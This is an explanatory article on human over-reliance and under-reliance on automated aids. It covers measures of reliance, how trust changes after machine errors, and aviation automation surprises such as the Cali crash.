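# Human error with automation: mismatched expectations, over-reliance and under-reliance

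## What do over-reliance and under-reliance mean, and how are they measured?

Human error with automation covers the mistakes people make when a machine does part of their work and they remain responsible for the result. Pilots work this way with autopilots, radiologists with software that marks suspicious spots on a scan, and drivers with cars that keep their own lane. Research on these mistakes comes mostly from human factors, the study of how people and equipment work together, and it focuses mostly on two failures. Over-reliance is depending on a machine when doing so makes the result worse. Under-reliance is ignoring or underweighting a machine when using it would make the result better. Often the cause is an expectation mismatch, in which the person expects the system to do one thing and it does another.

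*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) describes real cases of over-reliance and under-reliance. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course until it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of their benefit.

### A screener and an alarm

An airport security officer looks at an X-ray image of a bag and decides within seconds whether the bag is harmless or might hold a prohibited item. This decision determines whether the bag goes on to a second search, according to *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*. In recent years airports have also had software that marks possible explosives in the image. *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* classes this as a low level of automation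 because the officer still decides.

The software is an automated aid, which means that it detects, diagnoses, advises or acts on part of a task for which a person remains responsible. Its reliability is the share of cases in which it is right. The officer's reliance is any behaviour that depends on the aid. Researchers who study alarms often divide this behaviour into compliance, which is acting on an alarm, and "reliance" in a narrower sense, which is taking no action while the aid is silent.

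Suppose the software leaves a bomb unmarked and the officer clears the bag because she sees no mark. She has made an omission error, which means missing a problem because the aid did not report it. If the software instead marks a block of cheese and she orders a search because of the mark, she has made a commission error, which means acting on the aid's wrong advice.

Her decisions can also go wrong without any aid, and signal detection theory supplies the vocabulary for that. Stopping a bag that holds a threat is a hit, and clearing it is a miss. Stopping a harmless bag is a false alarm, and clearing it is a correct rejection. Two separate things determine how often each occurs. Sensitivity, written d′, is how well the officer can tell threats from harmless objects. The response criterion, written c, is how much evidence she requires before she calls something a threat. *Measuring the Human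 Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), which applies the theory to people checking AI-assisted work, gives the standard formulas. With H for the hit rate and F for the false-alarm rate:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z turns a proportion into a distance from the middle of a normal curve, counted in standard deviations. An officer who stops 84% of threats and 16% of harmless bags has a d′ of about 2 and a c of 0. Suppose her supervisor then complains about queues, and she begins to stop 69% of threats and 7% of harmless bags. Her d′ is still about 2 because she reads the images as well as before, but her c has risen to about 0.5 because she now needs more evidence before she stops a bag.

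No criterion eliminates both false alarms and missed detections, and the US National Research Council describes baggage screening as always a trade-off between the two. The best criterion depends on how common threats are and how good or bad each outcome is. If one bag in 1,000 held a threat and both kinds of mistake were equally bad, the officer should stop a bag only when a bag with a threat would be at least 999 times as likely as a harmless bag to produce the image. Missing a bomb is far worse than searching a bag needlessly, so the threshold should be much lower. The Transportation Security Administration, which runs US airport screening, puts a high priority on detection and therefore has many false alarms.

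### Misuse, disuse and trust

The usual terms for what goes wrong between a person and an automated aid come from a 1997 paper by Parasuraman and Riley. They define use as operators voluntarily switching automation on or off. Misuse is over-reliance, which can lead to failures of monitoring (often called complacency in later work) and biased decisions (automation bias). Disuse is neglect or underuse, which they attribute most often to false alarms. Abuse is when designers and managers automate a function without due regard for the effects on the people who must work with it. For example, an airport abuses automation if it installs a detector that constantly gives false alarms and then cuts the time officers have to check each bag. Parasuraman and Riley add that abuse can promote both misuse and disuse, so an operator's error may have begun with a designer's or manager's decision.

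Misuse and disuse are behaviours, and Lee and See wrote partly to caution against treating them as simply too much or too little trust. They define trust as a person's attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help achieve her goals when the outcome is uncertain and she has something to lose. In the framework they borrow from social psychology, beliefs inform this attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour if circumstances allow.

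For the officer, the belief might be that the software catches nine explosives in ten. Her trust is her readiness to leave explosives to it, and her behaviour is the half-second glance she gives an unmarked bag. Each can change without the others changing. Lee and See point out that operators may trust an aid and intend to use it, yet lack the time to engage it or find that engaging it takes more effort than it saves. People may also rely on systems they distrust. In think-aloud sessions and interviews for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students described AI systems as prone to making things up and weak at mathematics, but relied on them anyway. "If I am stuck at 2 AM, AI is my only option," one explained. Such interviews cannot show how common this pattern is, but they do show that a low trust score need not mean low use.

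Trust can fit the aid well or badly, and Lee and See distinguish several ways in which it can miss.

- **Calibration** is the match between a person's trust and the aid's actual capability. Overtrust exceeds the capability, and distrust falls short of it.
- **Resolution** is how finely trust registers differences in capability. An officer who works with two detectors, one far better than the other, and trusts them almost equally has poor resolution.
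- **Specificity** is how closely trust attaches to a particular function or moment. With high functional specificity, the officer trusts the software on explosives and doubts it on knives. With high temporal specificity, her trust drops when a crowded bag makes the software less dependable and recovers with the next bag.

Calibration is easier to define than to measure, because a rating of six on a seven-point trust questionnaire doesn't naturally correspond to any percentage of correct alarms. Most experiments therefore measure behaviour instead, by counting errors.

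### Two error rates

*A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001) measures over-reliance as P(human error | aid wrong), which is how often a person errs when the aid is wrong, and under-reliance as P(human error | aid right), which is how often they err when it is right. In an experiment where students searched photographs for a camouflaged soldier, the over-reliance rate was .27 and the under-reliance rate was .13.

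In a hypothetical test, an officer screens 100 bags, 40 of which contain a threat, using software that classifies 80 of the 100 correctly.

| Software | Bag | Aid is | Bags | Officer's errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | Threat | Right | 32 | 3 cleared |
| Silent | Harmless | Right | 48 | 5 searched |
| Silent | Threat | Wrong | 8 | 5 cleared (omission) |
| Alarm | Harmless | Wrong | 12 | 3 searched (commission) |

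She errs on 8 of the 20 bags the software got wrong, so P(human error | aid wrong) is 40%. She errs on 8 of the 80 it got right, so P(human error | aid right) is 10%.

Many studies report a simpler measure, the share of decisions in which the person agrees with the aid. The officer agrees with the software on 80 of the 100 bags: 72 that both got right and 8 that both got wrong. A colleague who errs on 2 of the 80 bags the software got right and 2 of the 20 it got wrong also agrees with it on 80 bags (78 plus 2). Both have an agreement rate of 80%, although she made 16 errors and he made 4.

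Agreement has a further defect, which the two error rates share. A person may reach the aid's answer unaided. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, note that counting accepted advice cannot separate reliance from a judgment that happened to match. The usual remedy is to collect an answer before the advice appears and another one after it. Suppose that the officer had done this, with the same final results:

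| Aid is | Bags | First answer already matched | Switched to the aid's answer | Kept her own answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 80 | 60 | 12 | 8 |
| Wrong | 20 | 5 | 3 | 12 |

She made 8 errors on bags the software got wrong, but she had already made 5 of them before she saw its verdict. She switched from a correct answer to the software's wrong one in only 3 of 15 possible cases, or 20%. When her first answer was wrong and the software was right, she kept her wrong answer in 8 of 20 cases, or 40%. The two error rates made her look over-reliant on the software, but taking her first answers into account, she if anything relies on it too little.

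*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses a scheme of this kind and excludes every case where the first answer and the advice coincide, because reliance cannot be inferred there. Researchers have not settled on this method. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found that ten judged reliance by final decisions alone, ten took the first answer into account, and two used a third scheme based on the technology's influence. The older method, which considers only final decisions, counts a person who starts wrong, receives wrong advice and stays wrong as over-reliant, though the advice changed nothing. The newer method, which requires a first answer before the advice, also has drawbacks. Real screeners do not commit themselves before the software marks the image, and someone who has just given an answer may be more inclined to defend it.

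Reliance rates also depend on their denominators. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of teams answering questions with AI help, reports under-reliance in 3.9% of the opportunities for help and over-reliance in 1.7% of the cases where the humans were right at first. Under-reliance rose to 64.5% when one of two AI systems had backed a team's wrong answer. None of these figures is comparable to the .27 and .13 from the soldier photographs.

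### When following wrong advice is reasonable

Suppose that better software is right on 95 bags in 100, that the officer alone is right on 75, and that she cannot tell from the image which of the software's verdicts are wrong. Her best policy is to follow it every time. P(human error | aid wrong) is then 100%, the worst possible score, even though she trusts the software as much as she should. Dzindolet and colleagues define relying on an aid as misuse only where ignoring it would bring larger gains or smaller losses. Her reliance is therefore not misuse, although the error rate they use as a stand-in for the definition suggests that it is.

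*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) offers a way to tell the cases apart. It defines a person's reliance level as the probability that they follow the aid when they and the aid disagree, and compares it with the reliance level of a perfectly rational decision-maker who has the same information. Reliance loss is what the person loses by following the aid too often or too seldom, and discrimination loss is what they lose by following it on the wrong occasions.

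The officer with 80% reliable software disagreed with it on 35 bags and followed it on 15 of them. Had she picked the right side every time, she would have scored 95, since nobody can rescue the five bags on which both were wrong at first. Had she followed the software just 15 times but chosen those occasions perfectly, she would have scored 90. She scored 84. So five bags went to relying too little and six to relying at the wrong moments. (The perfect chooser is an upper limit, because the images may not hold enough information to pick correctly.)

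The distinction changes how we interpret experiments. In one that Guo and colleagues reanalysed, people answered law-school admission questions with AI advice, and the original researchers suspected that explanations had made them over-rely on it. Participants did follow the AI more often than was ideal, but this did them very little harm. Nearly all the avoidable loss came from accepting advice on the wrong questions, so telling participants to trust the AI less would hardly have helped. Guo and colleagues first calculated the ideal from the same answers they were studying, which made it a generous estimate, and then confirmed the result with a more cautious one.

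Signal detection theory can express the same split if good advice counts as the signal. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, did this with ten datasets and more than 41,000 human judgments, on tasks from skin-cancer diagnosis to spotting deepfakes. When people disagreed with the AI, they took its advice 34% of the time if it was right and 20% of the time if it was wrong. By the formulas above, those averages give a d′ of about 0.4 and a c of about 0.6, so people could barely tell good advice from bad and leaned towards their own answer. The sign of c depends on what counts as the signal. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* treats the machine's mistakes as the signal and describes over-reliance as a criterion that is too lenient towards the machine. Over-reliance gives a positive c in its formula but a negative c in Berger and colleagues' analysis.

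All these measures need someone who knows the right answer. In baggage tests, the examiners know it because they packed the bags. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, doubt that anyone knows it for much of what people now ask of AI. In their example, a hiker reaches a fork in the fog, and a tool recommends the left path as the shorter one, which it is. The hiker takes it, finds no shelter from the storm, slips and is hurt. There is no clear answer to whether the hiker relied on the tool appropriately, because the path's length was not all that mattered.

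Reliance on chatbots is harder to measure because, as Ibrahim and colleagues point out, a user may accept a language model's argument but reject its recommendation, or keep two paragraphs of its draft and discard the third. They suggest measuring how much of the model's text remains in the final version and checking, days or weeks later if necessary, whether the user reached the goal. But judging by outcomes makes the score depend partly on luck again, as it would for the hiker, who was unlucky.

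## Where do expectations of a machine come from, and how do they change?

People usually have expectations of an automated aid before they use it. Some come from general ideas about machines, and others from what they have read in its manual or heard about it from a salesman or colleague. Experience then corrects these expectations, though slowly and not always completely.

### Before the first use

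Small differences in how a system is described can change what people expect of it. Mayer, Rogers and Fisk (2009), in *Understanding Technology Acceptance*, ran three studies for the tractor maker Deere & Company on how to introduce new technology to its customers. Participants read subtly different descriptions of an automated system. In the last study, younger and older adults then used such a system to receive packages and dispatch trucks in a simulated warehouse. The descriptions changed what people expected and how much they depended on the system. This effect lasted through some early successes and failures but faded with practice, as participants began to judge the system by the errors it made when it raised an alarm. Both age groups behaved similarly, although the older adults tended to comply with the system and rely on it more.

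People also hold beliefs about machines in general. The best-known proposal is that people have a perfect automation schema, a tendency to think of automation as infallible. If so, they should start with more trust in a machine than in a human adviser, whom they know to be fallible. They should also lose more trust when a machine errs than when a person does, because only the machine's error contradicts what they expected.

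In three studies reported in *The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003), students at Cameron University in Oklahoma looked for camouflaged soldiers with the help of an automated detector. At first they considered the detector trustworthy and reliable. After seeing it make errors, they distrusted it even when it was reliable, unless the researchers had explained why it might err. The explanation was that the detector looked for shapes that people often take, and the shading of a tree can form such a shape. Students who knew this trusted and relied on the detector more, even when the trust was unwarranted. The explanation made the errors easier to excuse but did not make the detector more accurate, so it helps when the aid is good but does harm when the aid is poor.

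Later work split the schema into two parts. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* describes a questionnaire that measures high expectations of automation separately from all-or-none beliefs, which hold that automation either works perfectly or doesn't work at all. The two were only weakly correlated, and only all-or-none beliefs significantly predicted how much trust people lost after an error. People therefore seem to lose more trust because they treat one error as proof that the whole machine is broken, not because they thought highly of it.

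### Do people forgive a machine less than a person?

People might lose just as much trust in a human adviser who made the same error as a machine, so a fall in trust after a machine's error doesn't by itself show that people hold a special belief about machines. *The (Im)perfect Automation Schema* (Rieger, Kugler and colleagues, 2023) tested this with online participants, who did a simulated medical X-ray task with advice supposedly from an AI, a human expert or a human novice. Each participant had one adviser, whose advice was first perfect, then imperfect and then perfect again.

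Neither prediction held. Participants trusted the expert most, the AI less and the novice least, and rated their reliability in the same order. Trust fell when the advice became imperfect and recovered when it improved, and participants forgave all three advisers to a similar degree. In a short definition titled *Imperfect Automation Schema*, Rieger, Manzey and colleagues use that term for this pattern, in which trust in AI rises and falls as trust in people does but stays below trust in human experts. The pattern depends on comparing AI with experts, since comparing it only with the novice would have suggested that people favour machines.

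*Challenging presumed technological superiority when working with (artificial) colleagues* (2022), by several of the same researchers, had already found lower trust in machines than in people. In its first experiment, participants made loan decisions with advice from a person, an AI or a "decision support system". Their average trust rating was about 85 for the person, 76 for the AI and 78 for the decision support system. But the type of adviser made no difference to how reliable participants thought the advice was or how closely they followed it. However, participants who had experienced a failure strayed one and a half times as far from the recommendation as those who had not.

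Describing a machine in human terms does not seem to limit the loss of trust after a failure either. In *Anthropomorphic framing and failure comprehensibility influence different facets of trust*, participants watched an industrial robot that the researchers had described in either humanlike or technical language. After the robot failed, average trust fell from 85 to 64 and perceived reliability from 94 to 66. Neither the description nor how easy the failure was to understand significantly affected these ratings. The second result seems at odds with the soldier studies, where explanations helped. But the students in those studies learned in general terms why the detector might err, whereas the robot's failure was itself either understandable or puzzling. With only about 50 participants, the robot study could also easily have missed a modest effect.

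*How Terminology Affects Users' Responses to System Failures* points out that most of the earlier studies, which found that machines lose trust faster and for longer, used rule-based systems. This may explain the finding, because people expect a system with fixed rules to repeat its mistakes and so take one error as strong evidence of more to come. They may expect a self-learning AI to improve, as a person would, and forgive its mistakes more readily. If this is right, the perfect automation schema describes how people thought about an older kind of machine, and findings about it may not carry over to AI.

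### When people are told the wrong reliability

An aid's supplier may exaggerate its reliability, or a cautious manager may understate it. Barg-Walkow and Rogers (2016), in *The Effect of Incorrect Reliability Information on Expectations, Perceptions, and Use*, tested whether experience corrects the expectations such statements create. They told one group that an automated system was 90% reliable, a second group 75% and a third 60%. The true figure was 75% for everyone. Participants did two tasks at once, over two days in one experiment and four days in the other.

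At the start, all three groups expected the reliability the researchers had told them to expect. The 90% group had been given too high a figure, but after the first day its estimates no longer differed from the true reliability. The 60% group, which had been given too low a figure, never fully corrected its estimates. They stayed below the true reliability to the end, even in the four-day experiment.

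A general habit of underestimating imperfect aids would produce this asymmetry. It would pull the 90% group down towards the truth and hold the 60% group below it. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* reports that such underestimation is common and suggests that the perfect automation schema may cause it, since people who expect flawless work overreact to errors. The loan experiment counts against this explanation. Participants who had received only correct recommendations still put the adviser's reliability at about 86%, and they had no errors to overreact to. (Some caution was reasonable, because a limited run of correct answers does not prove that an adviser is always right.)

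The false statements had little effect on behaviour. Barg-Walkow and Rogers found few differences between the groups in how much they used the system, and use generally stayed level or rose with experience. In the warehouse, expectations affected use at first, but the effect had disappeared by the end. A false description may therefore affect use most in the first hours with an aid, though people asked for their opinion of the aid may still repeat the low figure days later.

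### How one failure changes an estimate

In the classic experiments on trust and failure, Lee and Moray (1992, 1994) had participants run a simulated orange juice pasteurisation plant for two hours a day over three days. Participants could switch each of the plant's three subsystems between automatic and manual control at any time. One subsystem failed occasionally in either mode. Muir, one of the first researchers to study trust in automation, had predicted that trust would drop quickly after a failure and recover slowly while the system worked. If use followed trust, participants should have switched to manual control after failures and gradually returned to automatic control.

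Dzindolet and colleagues recount in their 2001 report that some participants preferred manual control and others preferred the automation, and that most kept to their choice for the whole session, even after failures. Their expectations may still have changed. They also argue that the reliability a person expects of an aid matters only in comparison with some standard, such as how well the person expects to do without it. An operator who lowers her estimate of an automatic pump's reliability from 95% to 86% has no reason to switch it off if she thinks she would manage only 80% by hand.

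To see how an estimate might change from one case to the next, suppose that the airport security officer believes her software is right on 95% of bags. A simple learning rule, which psychologists call the delta rule, moves her estimate part of the way towards each new result:

new = old + 0.1 × (outcome − old)

The outcome is 1 if the software is right and 0 if it is wrong. The 0.1 is the learning rate, which sets how much weight the latest bag gets. One failure lowers her estimate from 0.95 to 0.95 + 0.1 × (0 − 0.95) = 0.855. If the software gets the next bag right, the estimate rises only to 0.8695. After ten correct results in a row it is 0.949, and the eleventh raises it above 0.95.

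The officer needs 11 successes to make up for one failure, even though the rule treats successes and failures the same way, because an estimate near 1 can fall much further than it can rise. At 0.95, a failure lowers it by 0.095 and a success raises it by only 0.005. At 0.5, either would move it by 0.05. Her estimate can therefore fall quickly and recover slowly even if she has no special dislike of machine error. She would lose faith in a human colleague at the same rate if she had thought equally well of him, and Rieger and colleagues found roughly this pattern.

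The same caution applies to *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021), in which 75 people did 40 trials of a memory task with an automated aid. Failures changed their trust more than successes did, but the delta rule produces that result whenever a person thinks the aid is right more often than not. Trust also showed outcome bias, the tendency to judge advice by how things turned out, and a contrast effect, the tendency to judge something by comparison with what came before it. A learning rule based only on whether the aid was right would not produce either effect.

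A fixed learning rate also does not explain the first-failure effect well. Human factors researchers use this term when the first failure after a good run lowers a person's trust more, or catches them more off guard, than later failures do. Under the delta rule with a rate of 0.1, a first failure lowers the officer's estimate by 0.095, and a second one straight afterwards lowers it by nearly as much, 0.0855. If she instead averaged every verdict she had ever seen, one failure after a long record would barely change her estimate. After 950 correct verdicts in 1,000, one more failure would lower it by about a tenth of a percentage point.

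People's behavior falls between these rules. In three experiments by Hutchinson, Strickland and colleagues (2022), students classified ships with an automated adviser. After each ship, they learned whether the advice had been right, then used a slider to estimate the probability that the next piece of advice would be right. The adviser's reliability often changed without warning. In one experiment, it began at 90%, fell to 70%, 50% or 30% for 40 ships, and returned to 90%. The students' estimates moved in the right direction but lagged behind the true figure and never fully reached it. The estimates also depended heavily on whether the last piece of advice had been right.

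A version of the delta rule with two speeds fits these estimates better overall than the single-speed rule or a plain average. It assumes that a person keeps a slow estimate and a fast one, normally reports the slow one, and switches to the fast one when the two are far apart. In an illustrative case, the learning rates are 0.05 and 0.4, the person switches when the gap exceeds 0.2, and both estimates start at 0.95. One failure takes the slow estimate to about 0.90 and the fast one to 0.57, so the person reports 0.57. If a success follows, the gap narrows and the person goes back to the slow estimate, now about 0.91. If a second failure follows instead, the reported figure falls to 0.34. The first failure therefore lowers the reported figure by 38 points and the second by 23, a clear first-failure effect. All-or-none beliefs would correspond to an even higher fast rate, since at a rate of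 1 a single failure would take the fast estimate to zero.

Two features of the ship experiments complicate this result. The slider returned to 50% before every rating, which may have drawn estimates towards the middle. The students also differed a great deal. Among those whose ratings clearly fitted one model, a model with no learning was the best fit for between 7% and 47%, depending on the condition, perhaps because some of them weren't trying to track the adviser.

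Reacting strongly to the latest result makes sense when a machine's reliability can change suddenly, for example after an attack on the system. When reliability is steady, reacting this way only makes a person's estimate of it less stable. In the ship experiments it was slightly counterproductive, because each block had a fixed number of correct answers, so a failure made a success on the next ship a little more likely.

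Under the delta rule, first impressions should not last. With a learning rate of 0.1, the starting estimate keeps only about 12% of its weight after 20 cases. That does not fit Barg-Walkow and Rogers's 60% group, whose low estimates persisted for days. Experiments by Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues also suggest that a poor start matters. Participants identified the dominant colour in an image with the help of an aid whose reliability changed over 300 trials. The researchers concluded that people should begin using automation only once it is reliable enough, which would be unnecessary advice if the effect of a bad start wore off after 20 cases.

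### Errors that nobody notices

All these rules assume that the person finds out whether the aid was right, which often doesn't happen outside the laboratory. If software is right on 80% of bags and the officer notices only half of its errors, she will count 90% of its verdicts as correct. Her estimate of its accuracy will settle near 90%, and more experience will not bring it closer to 80%.

*The Influence of Exposure and Error Type on Estimates of Automation Reliability* (2026) varies how long people use a decision aid and how noticeable its errors are. It considers both the calibration of people's reliability estimates and their sensitivity, meaning how well the estimates follow differences in the aid's true reliability. Someone who rates a 70% reliable aid at 55% and a 90% reliable aid at 75% is sensitive to the difference but badly calibrated. That person would correctly choose the better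 of the two aids, but might still do the job by hand when using the aid would be better.

An aid can also get worse without warning, such as when a camera lens becomes dirty or the products on a line change. Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids*, measured how large a decline must be before people report it. Sixty participants inspected smartphone screens for scratches with an aid that was 75% or 90% reliable during training. Over the next 100 screens, its reliability stayed the same or fell by 5 or 10 percentage points. Participants checked each of its verdicts and pressed a "Failure" button when they thought it had become less reliable overall. Each participant completed 12 of these scenarios.

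The model Tan and colleagues fitted to the results gives the following chances that a typical participant had pressed the button by the 100th screen.

| Reliability in training | No decline | 5-point decline | 10-point decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 31% | 68% | 91% |
| 90% | 9% | 55% | 94% |

After only 20 screens, the chance of a report was about 14% with either aid, even for a 10-point decline. By the end, people had an even chance of reporting a decline of 2.5 points if the aid had started at 75%, but only of 4.6 points if it had started at 90%. Tan and colleagues suggest that a good start creates a stronger expectation, so people dismiss the first extra errors as bad luck.

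Users of the weaker aid also reported a failure in 31% of cases where nothing had changed, so the 2.5-point figure alone does not show that they were more alert. Signal detection theory separates how well people distinguish a decline from no decline (d′) from how much evidence they need before reporting one (c). If a 5-point decline is the signal, the percentages in the table give a d′ of about 1.0 and a c of about 0 for the 75% aid, and a d′ of about 1.5 and a c of about 0.6 for the 90% aid. Users of the 90% aid were therefore better at detecting a decline but needed more evidence before reporting it. Their better detection makes sense, because a fall from 90% to 85% raises the number of errors by half, whereas a fall from 75% to 70% raises it by only a fifth.

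Participants also varied widely in how readily they reported a decline. When the 75% aid had not declined, someone one standard deviation more inclined to report than average had about a 75% chance of making a false report, compared with about 6% for someone one standard deviation less inclined. All participants knew the aid might get worse and had the job of watching for it. An inspector without this warning would probably take longer to notice a decline.

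The delta rule helps explain why small declines are hard to notice. With a learning rate of 0.1 and an aid that is steadily 90% reliable, the estimate still fluctuates from case to case with a standard deviation of about 7 points, which is larger than a 5-point decline. A lower learning rate would make the estimate steadier but slower to respond to a real change.

### Programmers who thought they were faster

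People sometimes can't observe the outcome they need to learn from. In 2025 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published a randomised trial by Becker, Rush and colleagues, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. Sixteen programmers worked on 246 tasks in software projects they knew well, and each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI tools. When AI was allowed, most used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

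Before the trial, the programmers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%. Afterwards, they estimated that it had cut it by 20%. Tasks on which they could use AI actually took 19% longer (confidence interval about 2% to 39%). Weeks of experience had lowered their estimate by only 4 points, and they still believed that AI had saved them time.

These programmers were experienced and knew the code they were working on, and they could see whether the AI's code worked. But they couldn't see how long the same task would have taken without AI. In terms of the learning rule, they had no outcome to compare with their estimate of the time saved. They had to judge by impressions such as how hard the work felt, and typing less can feel like saving time even when the programmer spends that time checking and correcting the AI's code.

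The slowdown was measured with the tools of early 2025. METR began a second trial later that year, and *We Are Changing Our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* reported on it in February 2026. Programmers who had also taken part in the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took 4% less, although both confidence intervals included no effect. METR considered these figures unreliable and thought they probably understated the time saved. Many programmers held back tasks that they did not want to do without AI, so the trial was likely to miss the work on which AI helped them most. METR thought AI was probably speeding programmers up more by early 2026 than it had a year before.

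## What happens when a machine does something its operator did not expect?

A wrong expectation of a machine can go unnoticed for years, as long as the machine happens to do what its operator expects. An automation surprise occurs when the machine does something else and the operator cannot immediately explain why. Much of the research on these surprises concerns airline pilots, who program a computer to fly the aircraft and then supervise it.

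### How a surprise develops

Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, collected accounts of surprises from pilots of the Boeing 737-300. In one, the crew had programmed the flight management system, the computer that steers an airliner along a planned route and height profile, to cruise at 31,000 feet. Air traffic control told them to level off at 29,000 feet, and they did, but they left the cruising altitude in the computer at 31,000. When the aircraft reached the point where it should have started down, it flew on level, and its speed fell from 280 knots to 190 before the pilots worked out the cause. When they started the descent, the computer took the aircraft down at 6,000 feet a minute to get back to the planned path. This triggered an air traffic control alert, and the aircraft reached its maximum speed.

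The surprise developed in four steps:

1. The pilots had a mental model, a working idea of how the system behaves. In their model, the aircraft would start down at the planned point.
2. The system acted on an input they were not thinking about, the old cruising altitude.
3. The display did not make this plain. The computer holds its data on many pages and can show only a little of it at a time.
4. The pilots went on acting on their model until the aircraft failed to descend.

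Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, conclude that surprises are most likely when a system acts without having just been instructed to, its users have gaps in their mental models of it, and it gives them weak feedback. They also found that crews usually discover the problem from the aircraft's behaviour rather than the displays, and by then they may have little time to recover.

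The hidden change is often a change of mode. A mode is a setting that determines how a system responds to an input, and modern autopilots have many. In one airliner that Sarter and Woods describe, pilots used the same display to enter either a descent angle or a descent rate, depending on the mode. An angle of 2.5 degrees looked almost the same on that display as a rate of 2,500 feet a minute. At 140 knots, a 2.5-degree descent loses about 620 feet a minute, so a pilot who meant to enter the angle but was in the rate mode would descend about four times as fast as intended.

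Mode confusion is a mistaken belief about which mode a system is in or what that mode does. It can cause a surprise, but either can occur without the other. A pilot may be confused about the mode for an hour without consequence, and the 737 crew were surprised even though they had engaged the mode they wanted.

Startle is the body's reaction to something sudden and intense, such as a loud bang. A thunderclap can startle a pilot who was expecting a storm, and a pilot can be surprised without being startled, as when an aircraft silently fails to descend. *Dealing With Unexpected Events on the Flight Deck* warns that an automation surprise may also bring on a startle that impairs performance, which would happen just when the pilot needs to find a new explanation.

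Mode confusion probably contributed to the crash of an Airbus A320 at Bangalore in 1990. The aircraft had entered a mode called open descent, in which the engines idle, the autopilot holds the chosen speed by raising or lowering the nose, and any altitude limits the crew has programmed have no effect. Pilots could enter this mode in three ways. Sarter and Woods believe the crew did so by selecting a lower altitude while the aircraft was within 200 feet of the previously selected one. The crew discovered the problem ten seconds before impact, too late to recover with the engines at idle.

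### What pilots could not predict

An earlier survey by Wiener found that the automation still sometimes surprised about 55% of Boeing 757 pilots with more than a year on the aircraft. About 20% agreed that it had modes and features they did not understand. Sarter and Woods put the same statements to 887 pilots of the 737-300 at one airline and asked them to describe what had happened. The 135 who replied gave broadly similar answers. They sent 28 reports of mode changes they had not commanded. Another 54 reports concerned entries the computer had rejected, often because the airline was flying three versions of the software and each required a slightly different format.

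Sarter and Woods then tested 20 pilots in a simulator on a one-hour flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Fourteen had experience on the aircraft, and six were finishing their training for it. Fewer than six of the 20 had trouble with any of the routine tasks, such as changing the route or entering a holding pattern, but unusual situations were much harder for them.

Just before takeoff, Sarter and Woods asked each pilot how to abandon the takeoff at 40 knots with the autothrottle on. The autothrottle controls engine power. Below 64 knots, it pushes the throttles forward again if the pilot only pulls them back, so the pilot also has to disconnect it. Sixteen of the 20 left this step out. When asked directly, three realised their mistake, and two were unsure but said they would hold the throttles back by hand just in case. The other four pilots gave the right answer at once, although one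 did not know the reason for it.

Only five pilots correctly predicted both of the main mode indications they would see during takeoff. Seven did not know how to leave the automatic approach mode late in the descent, which a pilot might have to do quickly to avoid another aircraft. Sarter and Woods also switched off the radio signal that guides an aircraft down to the runway. An indication that disappears is easier to miss than a warning that lights up, and some pilots took several minutes to notice that the indications had vanished from the display they were looking at.

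Some pilots knew the relevant facts but could not apply them to the situation, a problem psychologists call inert knowledge. Others were unaware of gaps in their knowledge. "I never knew that I did not know this," one said afterwards. Routine flying rarely exposes such gaps, because pilots can rely on a few familiar methods and avoid the rest.

Sarter and Woods designed the flight to expose weaknesses they already suspected, so these results do not show how often surprises occur in ordinary flying. De Boer and Hurts (2017), in *Automation surprise*, surveyed 200 Dutch airline pilots and found an average of about three surprises per pilot a year. Fewer than one in ten of the surprises they reviewed put the aircraft into an undesired state. Surprises were more common among pilots with less flying experience, in more complex modes and on duty periods longer than eight hours. A survey can count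 only surprises that pilots noticed and remembered, so mismatches between pilot and automation are presumably more frequent.

De Boer and Hurts attribute surprises more to the complexity of systems and their displays than to errors in pilots' thinking. *Models of Automation surprise*, which also draws on a field survey, compares an account based on the individual pilot's thinking with one in which people and equipment make sense of a situation together. The data fitted the second account well. If that account is right, telling pilots to concentrate harder will not, on its own, prevent most surprises.

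### The Cali crash

On the night of 20 December 1995, an American Airlines Boeing 757 was descending through a mountain valley towards Cali, Colombia. As Dzindolet and colleagues recount, the crew entered part of the code for a radio beacon near Cali into the flight management system. The computer listed the matching beacons, and the crew chose the first one, as they were used to doing. That beacon was at Bogotá, behind them. The aircraft began to turn towards it and soon afterwards hit a mountain. Four of the 163 people on board survived.

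According to the Colombian accident report, the choice seemed natural because the crew's charts identified Rozo, the beacon near Cali, by the letter R. The crew expected R to mean Rozo in the computer too. But in the computer's database, R stood for Romeo, a beacon near Bogotá, and pilots who wanted Rozo had to type its full name.

The display had also become less helpful. Earlier in the descent, the crew had told the computer to fly directly to Cali, which removed the points in between from their map, including the one where the controller had asked them to report. They were also in a hurry, because accepting an offer to land straight ahead on a different runway had left them less time to lose height. The cockpit voice recorder captured them asking where they were. They turned back towards the valley but kept descending, and when a ground-proximity warning sounded they pulled up with the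 speed brakes still extended.

The crew understood the mode, in which the computer was flying to a selected beacon as they intended, but they were wrong about which beacon it was. The accident also shows why noticing a surprise is not enough to recover from it. The pilots realised that something was wrong but continued the descent while they tried to work out what it was.

### Drivers who saw the obstacle and hit it

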